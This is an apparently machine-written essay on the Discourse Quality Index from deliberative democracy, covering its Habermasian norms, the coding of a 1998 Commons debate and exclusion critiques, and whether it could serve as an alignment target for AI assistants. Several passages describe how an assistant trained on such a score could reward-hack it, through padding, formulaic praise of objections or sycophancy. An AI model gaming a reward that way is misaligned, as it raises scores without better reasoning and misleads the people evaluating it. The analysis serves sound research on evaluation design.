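# Discourse quality measures from deliberative democracy as alignment targets for AI assistants

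## Deliberation, its measurement and alignment targets

Discourse quality measures are coding schemes that political scientists use to score how well people argue about public decisions. A coder reads a speech and records, for example, whether the speaker gave a reason and whether she acknowledged the other side's arguments. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the best-known scheme, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), and tried it out on a debate in the British House of Commons. Language models can now do the coder's work on any amount of text, which makes it possible to score AI assistants on the quality of their discourse, and perhaps to train them to score well.

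### Deliberative democracy and discourse ethics

The measures come from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory that puts discussion at the centre of democratic decisions. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) give a minimal definition of deliberation, in which people talk together about a shared concern and weigh what they want and value. They contrast deliberative democracy with aggregative democracy, which counts votes. Real democracies do both. A parliament, for example, talks first and votes if disagreement remains. The talk should help members understand the issue, their own interests and other people's, and find agreement where it exists.

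Much of the interest in deliberation goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 (Moulson 2026). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he uses "discourse" narrowly, to mean talk in which the speakers explicitly aim at an agreement based on reasons. People turn to it when ordinary understanding breaks down because someone disputes a claim, and the speaker must then defend the claim with reasons that could convince everyone. Under Habermas's rules for discourse, anyone able to speak may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. He bases a moral theory, discourse ethics, on these rules. Its central idea is that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in such a discussion.

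Two examples from parliaments show how much the quality of deliberation can vary. *Deliberative Politics in Action*, by Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, describes how René Rhinow, a German-speaking member of the Swiss Council of States, proposed writing freedom of language into the constitution, then withdrew the proposal because many French speakers opposed it. He gave peace between the language groups as his reason and did not trade the withdrawal for votes on something else, which would have been bargaining. At the other extreme, Claus Jäger interrupted an abortion debate in the German Bundestag to tell a colleague, "You deserve a slap in the face for that!"

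The philosophical basis for these norms is less secure than their wide use suggests. Habermas tried to derive his moral principle from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and Habermas gradually backed away from it. This matters little to political scientists who only want to know how parliaments talk, and Steiner and colleagues say they are not trying to defend Habermas's model. But a developer who wants an assistant to follow the norms cannot cite a proof that reason requires them, and has to argue for them on other grounds, such as that people endorse them or that they lead to better decisions.

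### Six norms and seven categories

Steenbergen and colleagues draw six norms from Habermas and like-minded theorists. Participation should be open to every competent person. Speakers should justify what they assert, and a justification is more useful the more tightly its premises connect to its conclusion. They should consider the common good, and may appeal to self-interest only if they show that it is compatible with the good of all. They should respect social groups, the proposals under discussion and their opponents' arguments. They should search for agreement, or at least a compromise acceptable to all sides, even though real politics often doesn't produce one. And they should be authentic, meaning sincere about what they want. Actual debates rarely come near this ideal, and the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) measures how far a given debate is from it.

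Steenbergen, Bächtiger, Spörndli and Steiner developed the Discourse Quality Index because theorists were making empirical claims that few people had tested, for instance that deliberation leads to better-informed preferences and more legitimate decisions. Political scientists who worked with data mostly took preferences as fixed and studied how institutions add them up. *Jürg Steiner, 1935-2020*, a tribute by his three co-authors (Bächtiger, Steenbergen and Spörndli, 2021), traces the index to a Swiss research project of 1999. Steiner wanted to know whether politicians in power-sharing systems like Switzerland's speak more for the common good than politicians in winner-takes-all systems like Britain's. At a conference he came across a paper in which Simone Chambers applied deliberative standards to Canada's constitutional debates, and it strongly influenced the index.

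Two researchers had earlier tried to quantify discourse. Jürgen Gerhards had scored the abortion debate in two German newspapers, and Katharina Holzinger had counted instances of arguing and of bargaining in nine meetings about a waste incinerator in Neuss. Steenbergen and colleagues objected that each captured only part of Habermas's account, and that neither author had checked whether independent coders would reach the same results.

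They therefore set four requirements. A measure should rest on a theory, because otherwise it is unclear what it measures. It should also record observable behaviour, apply across different settings, and be reliable, so that two coders with the same instructions give a speech the same codes. Theorists disagree about what deliberation is, and a measure that tried to capture every account would have been unwieldy and inconsistent, so the team chose Habermas's. His theory demands sincerity, which conflicts with the requirement of observability because coders cannot observe a speaker's true preferences. The index therefore leaves authenticity out.

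Coders apply the DQI to one speech at a time. A speech is whatever one person says at one point in the debate, so a member who takes the floor three times gives three speeches, and an interruption counts as a separate speech. Coders then look for a demand, which is a proposal about what should or should not be decided, and code only the parts of the speech that contain one. They would code an MP's call for tax relief on child care, but not a request that the minister clarify a figure. The DQI is limited to demands because they state what ought to be, and discourse ethics is a theory of how people settle such questions. This restriction is severe for assistants. For example, coders could not apply the DQI to an answer that explains how to repair a spreadsheet formula, because it contains no demand.

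The table shows how the norms turn into the seven categories.

| Norm | DQI category | What coders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Open participation | Participation | Whether an interruption disrupted the speaker |
| Justification | Level of justification | How completely the speaker links reasons to the demand |
| Common good | Content of justification | Whether the reasons appeal to group interests or to the common good |
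| Respect | Respect toward groups | How the speaker talks about the groups a policy would help |
| Respect | Respect toward demands | How the speaker treats what others propose |
| Respect | Respect toward counterarguments | Whether the speaker takes up objections, and in what tone |
| Search for agreement | Constructive politics | Whether the speaker offers a proposal that could reconcile the sides |
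| Authenticity | None | Nothing |

Assigning the codes takes judgment. Steiner and colleagues point out that the same term can express quite different degrees of respect depending on the situation, so a coder cannot just count respectful words. The need for judgment made the DQI slow and expensive to apply for twenty years. Because language models can take context into account, they have changed what the index can be used for.

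### The Commons debate of 27 February 1998

The test debate was officially titled "Women (Government Priorities)". It gave the Labour government elected in 1997 one of its first chances to present its ideas on women's issues, and the Conservatives one of their first chances to respond in opposition. According to the official record, Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1998), Harriet Harman, the secretary of state for social security and minister for women, opened at 9.37 am with plans for child care, pensions, low pay, lone parents and violence against women. The debate ran until 2.30 pm and fills 40,093 words by the count in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 27 February 1998 Series 6 Vol. 307* (1998).

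Steiner and Steenbergen coded the text independently, then met to discuss their differences. They agreed that 56 speeches made a demand. Each speech required nine judgments, because the content of a justification can receive up to three codes. Before any discussion, they agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments, or 91.5%.

This figure slightly overstates how reliable the index is, because three of the nine judgments did not vary in this debate: no speaker complained of an interruption, every speech mentioned the interests of some group, and nobody offered a compromise. Those three account for 168 of the agreements. On the other six, the coders agreed 293 times out of 336, about 87%, which is still high for decisions that need this much interpretation. Both coders had also helped to design the index, and people who had only the written instructions might well agree less.

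The lack of compromise is probably due in part to the setting. The House was debating a motion to adjourn, which lets members discuss a subject without deciding it, and the motion lapsed at half past two without a vote. Members therefore had little reason to compromise. A code of 0 for constructive politics can reflect the setting as much as the speaker, and this will also be true when the speaker is an assistant.

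Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list what the DQI misses, including the substance of arguments, sincerity, and sensitivity to the context and goals of a discussion. Steiner came to think it focused too much on individual speeches, and looked instead for moments when the quality of a whole discussion rises or falls. Deliberative theory has also changed. Early theorists asked for reasons and hoped for consensus. Many later ones, according to the 2018 survey by Bächtiger and colleagues, also welcome personal testimony and storytelling, partly because these come more easily to people whom formal argument tends to exclude. They also count a discussion as successful if it clarifies a conflict that it cannot resolve. Mutual respect and freedom from coercion are the ideals that nobody has seriously challenged. An assistant aligned to the 2003 DQI would therefore learn mostly the earlier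 version of the theory.

The survey *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) mentions newer measures, including indexes of listening quality and deliberative reasoning, and AQuA, an automated score that combines 20 features of a comment. But researchers still use the DQI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses it as the main measure of group discussions in online chat, but replaces the participation category with general engagement in the conversation. In that study, a language-model judge, which scores text against written instructions, codes every message three times.

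### Reward signals and evaluation criteria

An assistant begins as a language model trained to continue text, and developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts a single score for any answer. The assistant then writes many answers, and an algorithm uses their scores as the reward signal, changing the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A language-model judge can supply the reward signal instead of a model trained on human comparisons, and the judge's instructions could be the coding rules of the Discourse Quality Index (DQI).

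The same measure can serve as an evaluation criterion. Developers give a finished assistant a fixed set of prompts, score its answers and report the result, but they don't use the scores to update the model.

Using a measure for training rather than evaluation changes what it has to be able to do. Suppose a judge gives long answers a slightly higher code for justification than they deserve. In an evaluation, every assistant's score comes out a bit high, but the ranking stays the same unless one assistant is much wordier than the rest. In training, longer answers earn more reward, so the assistant learns to write longer answers whether or not its reasons improve. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

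A reward signal has to remain accurate on whatever answers training produces, including strange ones that no coder has seen, whereas an evaluation criterion only has to be accurate on the answers that assistants ordinarily give. A reward signal also has to distinguish slightly better answers from slightly worse ones, because training otherwise has no basis for favoring the better ones. This is difficult for an index whose categories have between two and four levels each.

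Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The score was correlated with quality among people who were not trying to raise it, but people who are trying can find ways to raise it without improving quality.

All the evidence from the Commons debate concerns MPs who could not have been trying to score well on the index, because they spoke in February 1998 and work on the index began the following year.

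### Norms of discourse as an alignment target

Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximize. In looser use it is the description of good behaviour that people train a model toward or judge it by. A set of human comparisons can play this part, and so can a short list of written principles. (What OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes is a different idea despite the name: it trains a model to reason over written safety rules before answering, and has no connection with democratic deliberation.)

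In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue for something close to using norms of good discourse as an alignment target. They observe that developers have mostly tried to remove harmful speech one problem at a time, which leaves open what good speech would be. They argue that the answer depends on the purpose of the conversation. Scientific talk should be accurate and separate fact from opinion. Creative talk should be original and may break most rules. Democratic talk has to let people with different beliefs cooperate, so it needs civility, honesty about one's own views and a willingness to justify one's actions. They cite Habermas's ideal speech situation as a demanding version of these democratic norms and think that designers of language technology can approximate its virtues. They also suggest that their framework could help people and machines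 evaluate real conversations, though they did not test this and call their survey of the norms impressionistic.

Two of their reservations apply directly to the DQI. They doubt that any single standard fits everything an assistant says. If they are right, a high DQI score would be a merit in an answer about rent control but irrelevant or even a flaw in a satirical poem. They also reject applying citizens' norms to machines unchanged, since an assistant is not a citizen and has no right to free speech, and people need not tolerate the opinions it appears to hold. They still want assistants to show the qualities of democratic discourse, but without claiming a participant's standing. The DQI's participation category, for example, measures whether others let the speaker speak, but for an assistant it would be more sensible to measure whether the assistant leaves room for the user.

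Klingefjord and colleagues offer a more general test, six criteria that any alignment target should meet:

- Fine-grained: the target gives specific guidance for specific contexts, since a few vague principles cannot cover advice to doctors, parents and quarrelling couples.
- Generalizable: its guidance carries over to situations that nobody foresaw.
- Scalable: it gets better as more people contribute to it.
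- Robust: a faction or a rich outsider would find it hard to bend.
- Legitimate: the people whom the model affects recognize and endorse its values.
- Auditable: people can inspect the target and trace which values shaped a given answer.

The list of criteria comes from a team with its own candidate, a "moral graph" of which values people consider wiser in which context. They built it from chatbot interviews with 500 Americans, 89% of whom thought the result fair. The criteria favor targets made from public input, as the moral graph is, but they are still reasonable, and the DQI's record on them is mixed. The index is unusually easy to audit, because every code follows from a published rule that anyone can check against the text. It has little legitimacy as a target, because four scholars took its norms from one philosophical tradition and no public process has endorsed them for assistants.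 It does not improve with more contributors, since it does not collect anyone's values, and the demand rule limits how far it generalizes.

The six criteria do not cover reward hacking. Klingefjord and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to people who want to influence the target, and they leave training to future work. An assistant trained on a target that satisfies all six criteria could still learn to earn reward without reasoning any better.

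## Justification: whether reasons are given and to whom they appeal

Two of the seven DQI categories, level of justification and content of justification, deal with the reasons that speakers give for their demands.

### The four levels

Suppose a speaker demands X and gives Y as the reason. Steenbergen and colleagues call the inference complete if the speaker also makes clear why X would contribute to Y (or, for a demand that X should not happen, why X would detract from Y). The four codes build on this idea:

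- 0, no justification: the speaker says that X should or should not happen and gives no reason.
- 1, inferior justification: the speaker gives a reason but does not link it to X, or only offers illustrations.
- 2, qualified justification: the speaker makes one complete inference. Other, incomplete inferences in the same speech do not lower the code.
- 3, sophisticated justification: the speaker gives at least two complete justifications, either for one demand or for two different ones.

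The 1998 Commons debate contains examples of all four. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, asked the government for a firm commitment to keep supporting "fair play for women", an equality exercise begun under the previous government, but gave no reason. The coders doubted that the reason would have been obvious to other MPs, so they gave her a 0.

Jacqui Lait, also a Conservative, asked whether people could spend a child care allowance on washing machines if they did not need receipts to claim it. The coders read this as an implicit demand for receipts and gave it a 1, because Lait offered no argument or evidence for her suggestion that people would waste the money.

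David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, supported taxing men and women separately. He said abused women sometimes find it hard to leave home and that separate taxation helps give them the courage to go. This links the policy to a benefit, so he scored 2 for justification. Beverly Hughes of Labour demanded family-friendly employment policies that extend to fathers. She gave three reasons: some parents want to look after their own children, juggling work and child care gets much harder with two or three children, and many children benefit from their father's daily care. She scored 3.

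The line between 1 and 2 is less clear than the definitions suggest. The coders faulted Lait for not backing up her suggestion, but the same seems true of Rendel, who offered no evidence that separate taxation affects whether women leave. Lait did indicate how a lack of receipts could lead to misspending. Unsurprisingly, the two coders had the most trouble with this category. Before discussion, they agreed on the level of justification for 41 of the 56 speeches, and it accounts for 15 of their 43 disagreements across the whole index. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.615, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a lower weighted kappa of 0.27 for two language-model judges on a different set of debates.

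Speakers do not have to spell out every step of their reasoning. Hughes's first reason, for example, leaves listeners to work out that flexible employment would let parents stay with their children. Steenbergen and colleagues accept an implicit link if the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understood it.

They do not argue for setting the top code at two complete justifications. The best argument is probably that a demand with two independent reasons still has some support after an opponent refutes one. But this only works if both reasons support the same demand, and a speaker who makes two related demands with one complete reason for each also gets a 3, although neither demand is better supported than Rendel's. The rule also gives a 3 to a speaker who briefly mentions two reasons and only a 2 to one who examines a single reason thoroughly. A 2009 revision, which Deliberative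 Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* summarizes, addresses this second problem by splitting the top level in two. "Broad" sophisticated justification keeps the old rule, and "in depth" is for speakers who examine at least one justification from several viewpoints, in a nearly scientific way.

### Group interests and the common good

For content of justification, coders assign a 0 if a speech mentions the interests of one or more groups or constituencies, and a 1 if it is neutral, mentioning neither group interests nor the common good. They code appeals to the common good as 2a if they are utilitarian, invoking the greatest good for the greatest number. Code 2b covers appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which in the DQI's version means that helping the least advantaged serves the common good. One speech can receive 0, 2a and 2b together.

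The coders looked for explicit references but applied this standard generously. They coded any statement about costs or benefits to society as a whole as 2a. A speaker could receive 2b for mentioning a group clearly among the worst off, such as poor women, without calling them disadvantaged.

Jackie Ballard, a Liberal Democrat, received both 2a and 2b. Questioning a cut to the single-parent benefit, she described a constituent on income support and asked the government to consider back-to-work benefits for the many people in that situation, who have no savings to fall back on (2b). She then said that forcing carers out to work was not in society's best interests (2a). She was also coded 0 because she mentioned group interests, as was every other speaker.

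The coders found appeals to the common good easier to judge than the level of justification. They agreed on the first appeal in 49 of 56 speeches and on a second in 54. Six of the seven disagreements about the first were over whether the speaker had appealed to the common good at all.

The codes run from 0 to 2 but do not form a simple scale from bad to good. In a debate about women, nearly everyone will mention women's interests, so the 0 partly records the topic. A single reference to poor women can produce both a 0 and a 2b. No code records whether a speaker who appeals to self-interest has reconciled it with the common good, as the norm requires. Steenbergen and colleagues are often more interested in the balance between the two kinds of appeal than in either one alone. The 2009 revision makes this explicit by putting speeches that mention both in the middle of the scale, along with neutral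 ones.

In *The Politics of Justification?*, Lord and Tamvaki (2011) revise the 2003 codes for the European Parliament and make them more detailed. They separate justifications that appeal to interests, to values and to rights, following Habermas's view that legitimate laws have to answer questions of all three kinds. The 2003 codes have no obvious place for a speaker who opposes a law because it violates someone's rights. Lord and Tamvaki also ask whether a speaker has in mind the common good of a national public, of Europeans in general, or of everyone the law affects, including outsiders.

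The same question arises for an assistant with users in many countries. If an answer calls a tariff "good for society", "society" may mean the user's country or everyone the tariff affects, and code 2a covers both. Personal advice raises a different problem. If a user asks which pension to choose, the best reasons concern her age, income and plans. An answer that gives only those reasons would probably get a 1, and the assistant could raise it to a 2 by adding an unrequested remark about the national economy.

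### Strength, soundness and length

The level code does not measure an argument's strength or soundness, so a speaker can reach the top level with a bad argument. *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) explains that coders check whether a speaker offers support and connects it to a conclusion. They do not judge whether the support is compelling or the connection persuasive, and they do not check whether the reasons are true.

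Coders are restricted to judging form partly on principle. On Habermas's account, only the participants can decide what counts as a good reason, so coders who graded arguments would be substituting their own judgment for the participants'. An outsider can still check whether a speaker has set out reasons in a form that others can criticize. The restriction is also practical, because coders agree fairly easily about form. In the applications that Bächtiger and colleagues cite, kappa for the level of justification ranged from 0.62 to 0.97.

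Because of this restriction, Bächtiger and colleagues have more confidence in the index when it indicates low quality than when it indicates high quality. An argument without reasons is unlikely to persuade anyone, but one with clearly linked reasons can still be weak. For a developer, the level code is therefore more useful for finding recommendations that lack reasons than for ranking answers that all have them.

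Two other measures show a wide gap between giving reasons and arguing well. In the online discussions that *Examining Discursive Features in Crowdsourced Deliberation* analyzes, 71% of comments gave reasons but only 8% presented evidence. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* treats predicting argument quality as a separate task. It reports that language models do this about as well as people, but that people are not particularly good at it. A developer adding a score for argument strength would therefore have trouble finding a reliable one.

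Longer passages also do not necessarily score higher. Gillan's 63-word passage earned a 0, and Rendel's 51-word passage earned a 2. But longer speeches have more room for a second complete inference, and Bächtiger and colleagues warn that a clever speaker can hide a weak main argument under a mass of elaborate support. The 2003 scale limits the advantage of length because the code stops rising after two complete justifications. Lord and Tamvaki's version scores the number of justifications, so it rewards length more directly and could encourage padding if used as a training reward.

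In ordinary conversation, people mostly state conclusions and only hint at their reasons, because they expect others to fill in the rest. A coder who does not share their background may therefore miss a justification that everyone present understood.

### Coding an assistant's replies

The table applies the 2003 rules to invented replies from an assistant. Most are to a user who asked whether a city should make its buses free.

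| Reply | Demand? | Level of justification |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40,000 people ride the buses each day" (a correct answer to a question about numbers) | No | Not coded |
| "Yes, it should." | Yes | 0 |
| "Yes. Think of traffic, tourism and fairness." | Yes | 1 |
| "Yes, because many drivers would switch to the bus, which would cut traffic," followed by good evidence from similar cities | Yes | 2 |
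| "Yes, because tourists like free things and would come back, and because the city would save paper on tickets." | Yes | 3 |
| A fair summary of the arguments on both sides that leaves the choice to the user | No | Not coded |
| "I won't write a leaflet accusing the mayor of taking bribes, because you have no evidence for it." | Doubtful | Not coded, or 2 |
| "Which routes do you have in mind?" | No | Not coded |

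A correct one-line answer usually can't be coded, because most such answers state a fact rather than make a demand. If it contains a demand, it gets a 0 however correct it is. A list of weak reasons gets the top code if the assistant connects at least two of them to the demand, so it scores higher than a single strong reason backed by good evidence. A list that only names topics gets a 1.

The refusal is harder to code because "I won't write it" announces a decision instead of proposing one, so on a strict reading there is nothing to code. But Steenbergen and colleagues found an implicit demand in Lait's question about washing machines, and a coder could similarly take the refusal to mean that nobody should publish the leaflet. If the assistant instead said "you shouldn't publish this, because you have no evidence for it", the demand would be explicit and would earn a 2. Two refusals that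 give the same reasons can therefore be coded differently because of their wording.

A demand can be phrased as a question, as Gillan, Lait and Rendel all phrase theirs, but a question that only asks for clarification is not coded. This leaves a gap when the measure is applied to an assistant, because asking which routes the user means may well be the most helpful response.

The balanced summary is a more serious case because it arises in political controversies, the setting the DQI was made for. An assistant that declines to take sides makes no demands, so the index has nothing to code. Automating the index does not change this, because the language-model judge in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* also codes a message only if it has a relevant part.

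An uncoded reply drops out of the average instead of lowering it as a 0 would. An assistant that recommended something in only one of fifty replies could get a high average by justifying that recommendation well. Anyone who reports DQI scores for an assistant should therefore also report what share of its replies could be coded.

### The objection from exclusion

Some political theorists think standards like these are unfair to many of the people they measure. The best-known critics are the philosopher Iris Marion Young and the political scientist Lynn Sanders. As Bächtiger and colleagues summarize them, both think the emphasis on rational, dispassionate discussion forces everyone into the same way of speaking. Sanders argues that this way of speaking suits a privileged few and that many disadvantaged people do not use it. Both want deliberation to include testimony, storytelling and rhetoric.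 According to *How to Account for Asymmetries in Deliberative Dialogues*, Young thought deliberative processes would disadvantage ethnic minorities, women and working-class men.

Young also distrusted the authority of the educated style. She observed that many academics are good at sounding measured, as though they were above interest and passion, and that speakers can use this manner to manipulate an audience.

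The coding rules partly support the objection. Suppose a mother tells a public meeting how a benefit cut left her unable to heat her home, and ends by asking the council to restore the benefit. If the coder treats her story as an illustration, she gets a 1. An official who says that restoring the benefit would reduce arrears and save on emergency housing gets a 3, even if he made up both effects. She may do better in the category for content, where a reference to people in poverty can get a 2b. Neither category counts emotion, although her distress may show the council how much the cut matters.

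The rule about implicit links can also favor advantaged speakers. A coder accepts an unstated step only if everyone present would understand it, so speakers whose assumptions are widely shared can leave out steps that speakers with less familiar experiences have to spell out to earn the same code.

Studies of actual participants do find social differences in scores. *Citizens at the forefront of the constitutional debate* reports that high-quality argumentation in Chile's 2015–2016 constitutional consultation came from the municipalities with the highest socioeconomic development. This finding compares municipalities, not individuals, and is not based on the DQI. Patricia Mockler's *Measuring the inclusiveness of deliberation* (2022), which directly addresses structural inequality and the DQI, is one of several studies in which politicians scored higher on the index than ordinary citizens.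 Gerber and colleagues (2018) studied Europolis, where citizens from across the European Union discussed its policies in small groups. Working-class participants scored lower, and the main reason was that they appealed less to the common good, not that they lacked justification.

The Europolis result counts against the simplest version of the objection, that working-class speakers fall short because they do not give reasons. It suggests that the content code may be the bigger problem. In general, though, a gap in scores may arise because the index undervalues what disadvantaged people say, or because it correctly reflects that they have had less practice, information and time to prepare. Young and Sanders's criticism of the standard itself depends on the first explanation. Under the second, the gap would be a reason to change the conditions under which people deliberate, not the standard.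 Both explanations predict the same gap, so we can't distinguish them from scores alone.

### Type II deliberation and codes for stories

Three of the DQI's four creators co-wrote the 2010 paper, and they concede a good deal in their reply. They distinguish two types of deliberation. The DQI measures Type I, the Habermasian kind, in which sincere speakers justify their positions at length, yield to the better argument and aim at consensus. Type II is a looser family of views that allow storytelling, rhetoric, humor and emotion, give more weight to outcomes, and relax or drop the sincerity requirement.

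Self-interest is also more acceptable under Type II. The paper cites Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, who argue that a group that never hears about people's interests is more likely to settle on a version of the common good that overlooks some of them. If they are right, the content code should not rank group interests lowest.

Bächtiger and colleagues want to keep some limits on what type II counts as deliberation. If any communication that influences people qualifies, the word loses its meaning and covers manipulation and threats as well as testimony. People may also tell their stories and then have no way to get from them to a decision. The paper cites two tests that the political theorist John Dryzek adopted. The first excludes communication that involves coercion or the threat of it. The second excludes communication that cannot connect the particular to the general. The mother at the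 council meeting passes both if her story is also about other families in her position.

They require a story to do at least one of three things: bring in information or perspectives the group would otherwise lack, give a voice to people who would otherwise be unfairly disadvantaged, or build the trust and respect that good deliberation needs. They also suggest dividing a discussion into stages. Stories can come early, when people need to feel at ease and learn about each other's lives, and the group can later turn what it has heard into arguments and weigh them.

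Young would accept much of this. She offered greeting, rhetoric and narrative as additions to argument, and held that participants must still ask each other for reasons and evaluate them critically. The main remaining dispute is whether a story has to become an argument before it can count toward a decision. Bächtiger and colleagues think that at some point it should, since a group has to compare claims to choose between them. This seems right for the final decision, but it doesn't justify giving the storyteller a lower mark, since her story may have made the later argument possible.

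Later versions of the index give stories some credit. The 2009 revision adds codes for storytelling and negotiation under the heading of type II deliberation. It cites research by Francesca Polletta and John Lee, who found that the openness of stories to interpretation helped people with marginalized views. But the storytelling code is separate from the level of justification, which still follows the old rule, so the mother would still get a 1 for her reasons. Whether the extra code makes up for this depends on how researchers combine the two. Recording that someone told a story is also much easier than judging whether it did any of the three things that Bächtiger and colleagues ask of it.

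A more recent version of the objection would apply even if a measure coded stories perfectly. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Pottle argues that the concepts and interpretations people bring to a debate disproportionately reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups, partly because of biases in mass communication. Marginalized citizens may then struggle to make themselves understood even under the fairest rules of discussion. On this view, allowing more kinds of speech has limited benefit, because listeners may lack the concepts to understand it.

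### Assistants with very different users

If a developer scores only the assistant's replies, users are not marked down for telling stories, but they may still be served badly. An assistant trained to score well on level of justification may learn to answer everyone with a recommendation and two linked reasons. This may suit a policy analyst who wants a memo, but it is a poor response to someone who has just described being evicted and wants to know what to do first. The standard excludes people more directly if the assistant applies it to users, for example by giving more space to the submissions that look best argued when it summarizes a public consultation.

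Whether a justification is complete also depends on the user. "The landlord has to go to court first, so don't move out yet" is complete for a tenant who knows that going to court takes time and that she can stay in the meantime. A tenant who has just arrived from another country may not see why the first half supports the second. In Parliament, the coders could ask what other MPs would have understood, since the MPs shared a setting and much of their knowledge. An assistant's users share much less, so a judge given only the reply can't properly apply the rule about implicit links. It also needs the conversation and whatever the user has revealed about what she knows.

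The staged approach suggests a better use for an assistant than scoring people's speech. A user could describe her experience in her own way, and the assistant could help her turn it into a demand with linked reasons that a council or court would take seriously, as lawyers and advocates already do for their clients. Pottle's argument shows how this could go wrong. Advantaged people's concepts are probably overrepresented in the text the assistant learned from, so its version might be more persuasive but leave out what mattered most to her. The assistant should therefore ask her whether the new version still says what she meant, even though the DQI would not code that question.

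## Respect for groups, demands and counterarguments

Three of the seven DQI categories measure respect toward the groups that a policy would help, toward other speakers' demands, and toward counterarguments. Steenbergen and colleagues include them because they regard respect as a precondition for serious listening. An assistant that learned from these categories might become more considerate, but it might also become more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

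### The codes and the 1998 examples

| Code | Groups | Demands | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only negative statements | Only negative statements | The speaker ignores them |
| 1 | Nothing explicitly positive or negative | Nothing explicitly positive or negative | The speaker acknowledges them but says something negative about them or the people behind them |
| 2 | At least one positive statement, whatever the negative ones | At least one positive statement, whatever the negative ones | The speaker acknowledges them neutrally |
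| 3 | No such code | No such code | The speaker acknowledges them and says something positive, whatever the negative statements |

Coders don't code respect toward demands if there is only one demand on the agenda and the speaker supports it, because they assume she respects it. They code respect toward counterarguments only if someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. They use a single code for how she treats all the counterarguments.

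In the Commons debate, Lorna Fitzsimons of Labour scored a 2 for respect toward groups by calling women's organisations "the unsung heroes of our communities". Nobody in that debate got a 0, so Steenbergen and colleagues take their example of that score from a 1997 debate. In it, Brian Wilson, also Labour, pointed out that many homeless people in England were Scottish or Welsh, and asked whether this undermined the nationalist argument that England prospers at Scotland's expense. They interpret him as implying that Scots exploit nationalism to get more aid. That reads a lot into a question about a nationalist argument, and a coder who reads this way could mistake criticism of a political position for contempt toward a people.

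Respect toward demands ranged over the whole scale. Margaret Hodge (Labour) complained that the previous government had let a man represent women's issues, and the coders inferred a demand that women should do it. When Bernard Jenkin (Conservative) asked sarcastically whether the House now wanted to "create man-free zones", the coders treated this as clear disrespect. Insulting the people behind a demand also counts as disrespect, as when Debra Shipley (Labour) called the Conservatives out of touch. Robert Syms (Conservative) received the top code for calling the Labour government's approach to women's issues "a positive step forward".

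Four exchanges illustrate the codes for counterarguments:

- 0: Syms put it to Jane Griffiths (Labour) that the position of women had improved over the past 20 years. She replied that she disagreed if he saw any reason for complacency, which left his claim unanswered.
- 1: Michael Fabricant, a Conservative, had criticized quotas, and Barbara Follett (Labour) corrected him on the law. He told her she was "absolutely right" and must know all about illegal discrimination, since her own party had practised it with women-only shortlists.
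- 2: Teresa Gorman, a Conservative, answered an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says".
- 3: Jacqui Lait raised a concern about funding pensions equally for men and women. Harriet Harman, the minister, replied that Lait "raises an important issue" and that the pensions review was discussing it with actuaries.

The two coders agreed on 49 of 56 speeches for respect for groups, and on 50 each for demands and counterarguments. Kappa was 0.75 for groups and 0.84 for demands, but only 0.56 for counterarguments. Both coders thought the counterargument category applied in just five speeches, and five of their six disagreements were about whether it applied at all. This debate therefore provides very little evidence on how reliably people can tell a counterargument score of 1 from a 2 or a 3, which matters when the coder is a language model.

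### One positive statement is enough

A speaker who calls nurses heroes and then criticizes them as lazy for ten minutes gets a 2 for respect toward groups. Steenbergen and colleagues knew that weighing the positive statements against the negative ones would be more precise, and that Gerhards had done something similar with a five-point scale. They rejected this approach because coders had trouble agreeing on subtle differences.

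The rule has odder effects on counterarguments. One negative remark lowers a speaker's score from 2 to 1, but a positive remark anywhere in the speech raises it to 3. Suppose a speaker answers an objection by correcting its main figure. A coder could well count this as a negative statement about the argument and assign a 1. If the speaker had begun with "that's an important point", the same rebuttal would get a 3. Harman's reply got a 3 although it did not say whether Lait was right.

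Harman may well have meant it, and she did report that someone was looking into the problem. But a minister who planned to do nothing could use the same words. If an assistant learned to open every reply to an objection with those words, the code would no longer distinguish the objections the assistant took seriously from the ones it didn't.

Coders also can't apply the rule literally. Fabricant told Follett that she was "absolutely right". Taken literally, that is as positive as anything Harman said, but the coders gave Fabricant a 1 because they recognized the sarcasm.

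### Politeness and agreement

Steenbergen and colleagues considered a fourth kind of respect, personal respect, which they describe as politeness. They left it out of the index and advised "extreme care" to anyone who adds it, because institutions often prescribe how their members address each other, and following these rules shows little about genuine respect. For example, Follett thanked Fabricant for his courtesy in giving way, in the middle of a reply that the coders found quite sarcastic.

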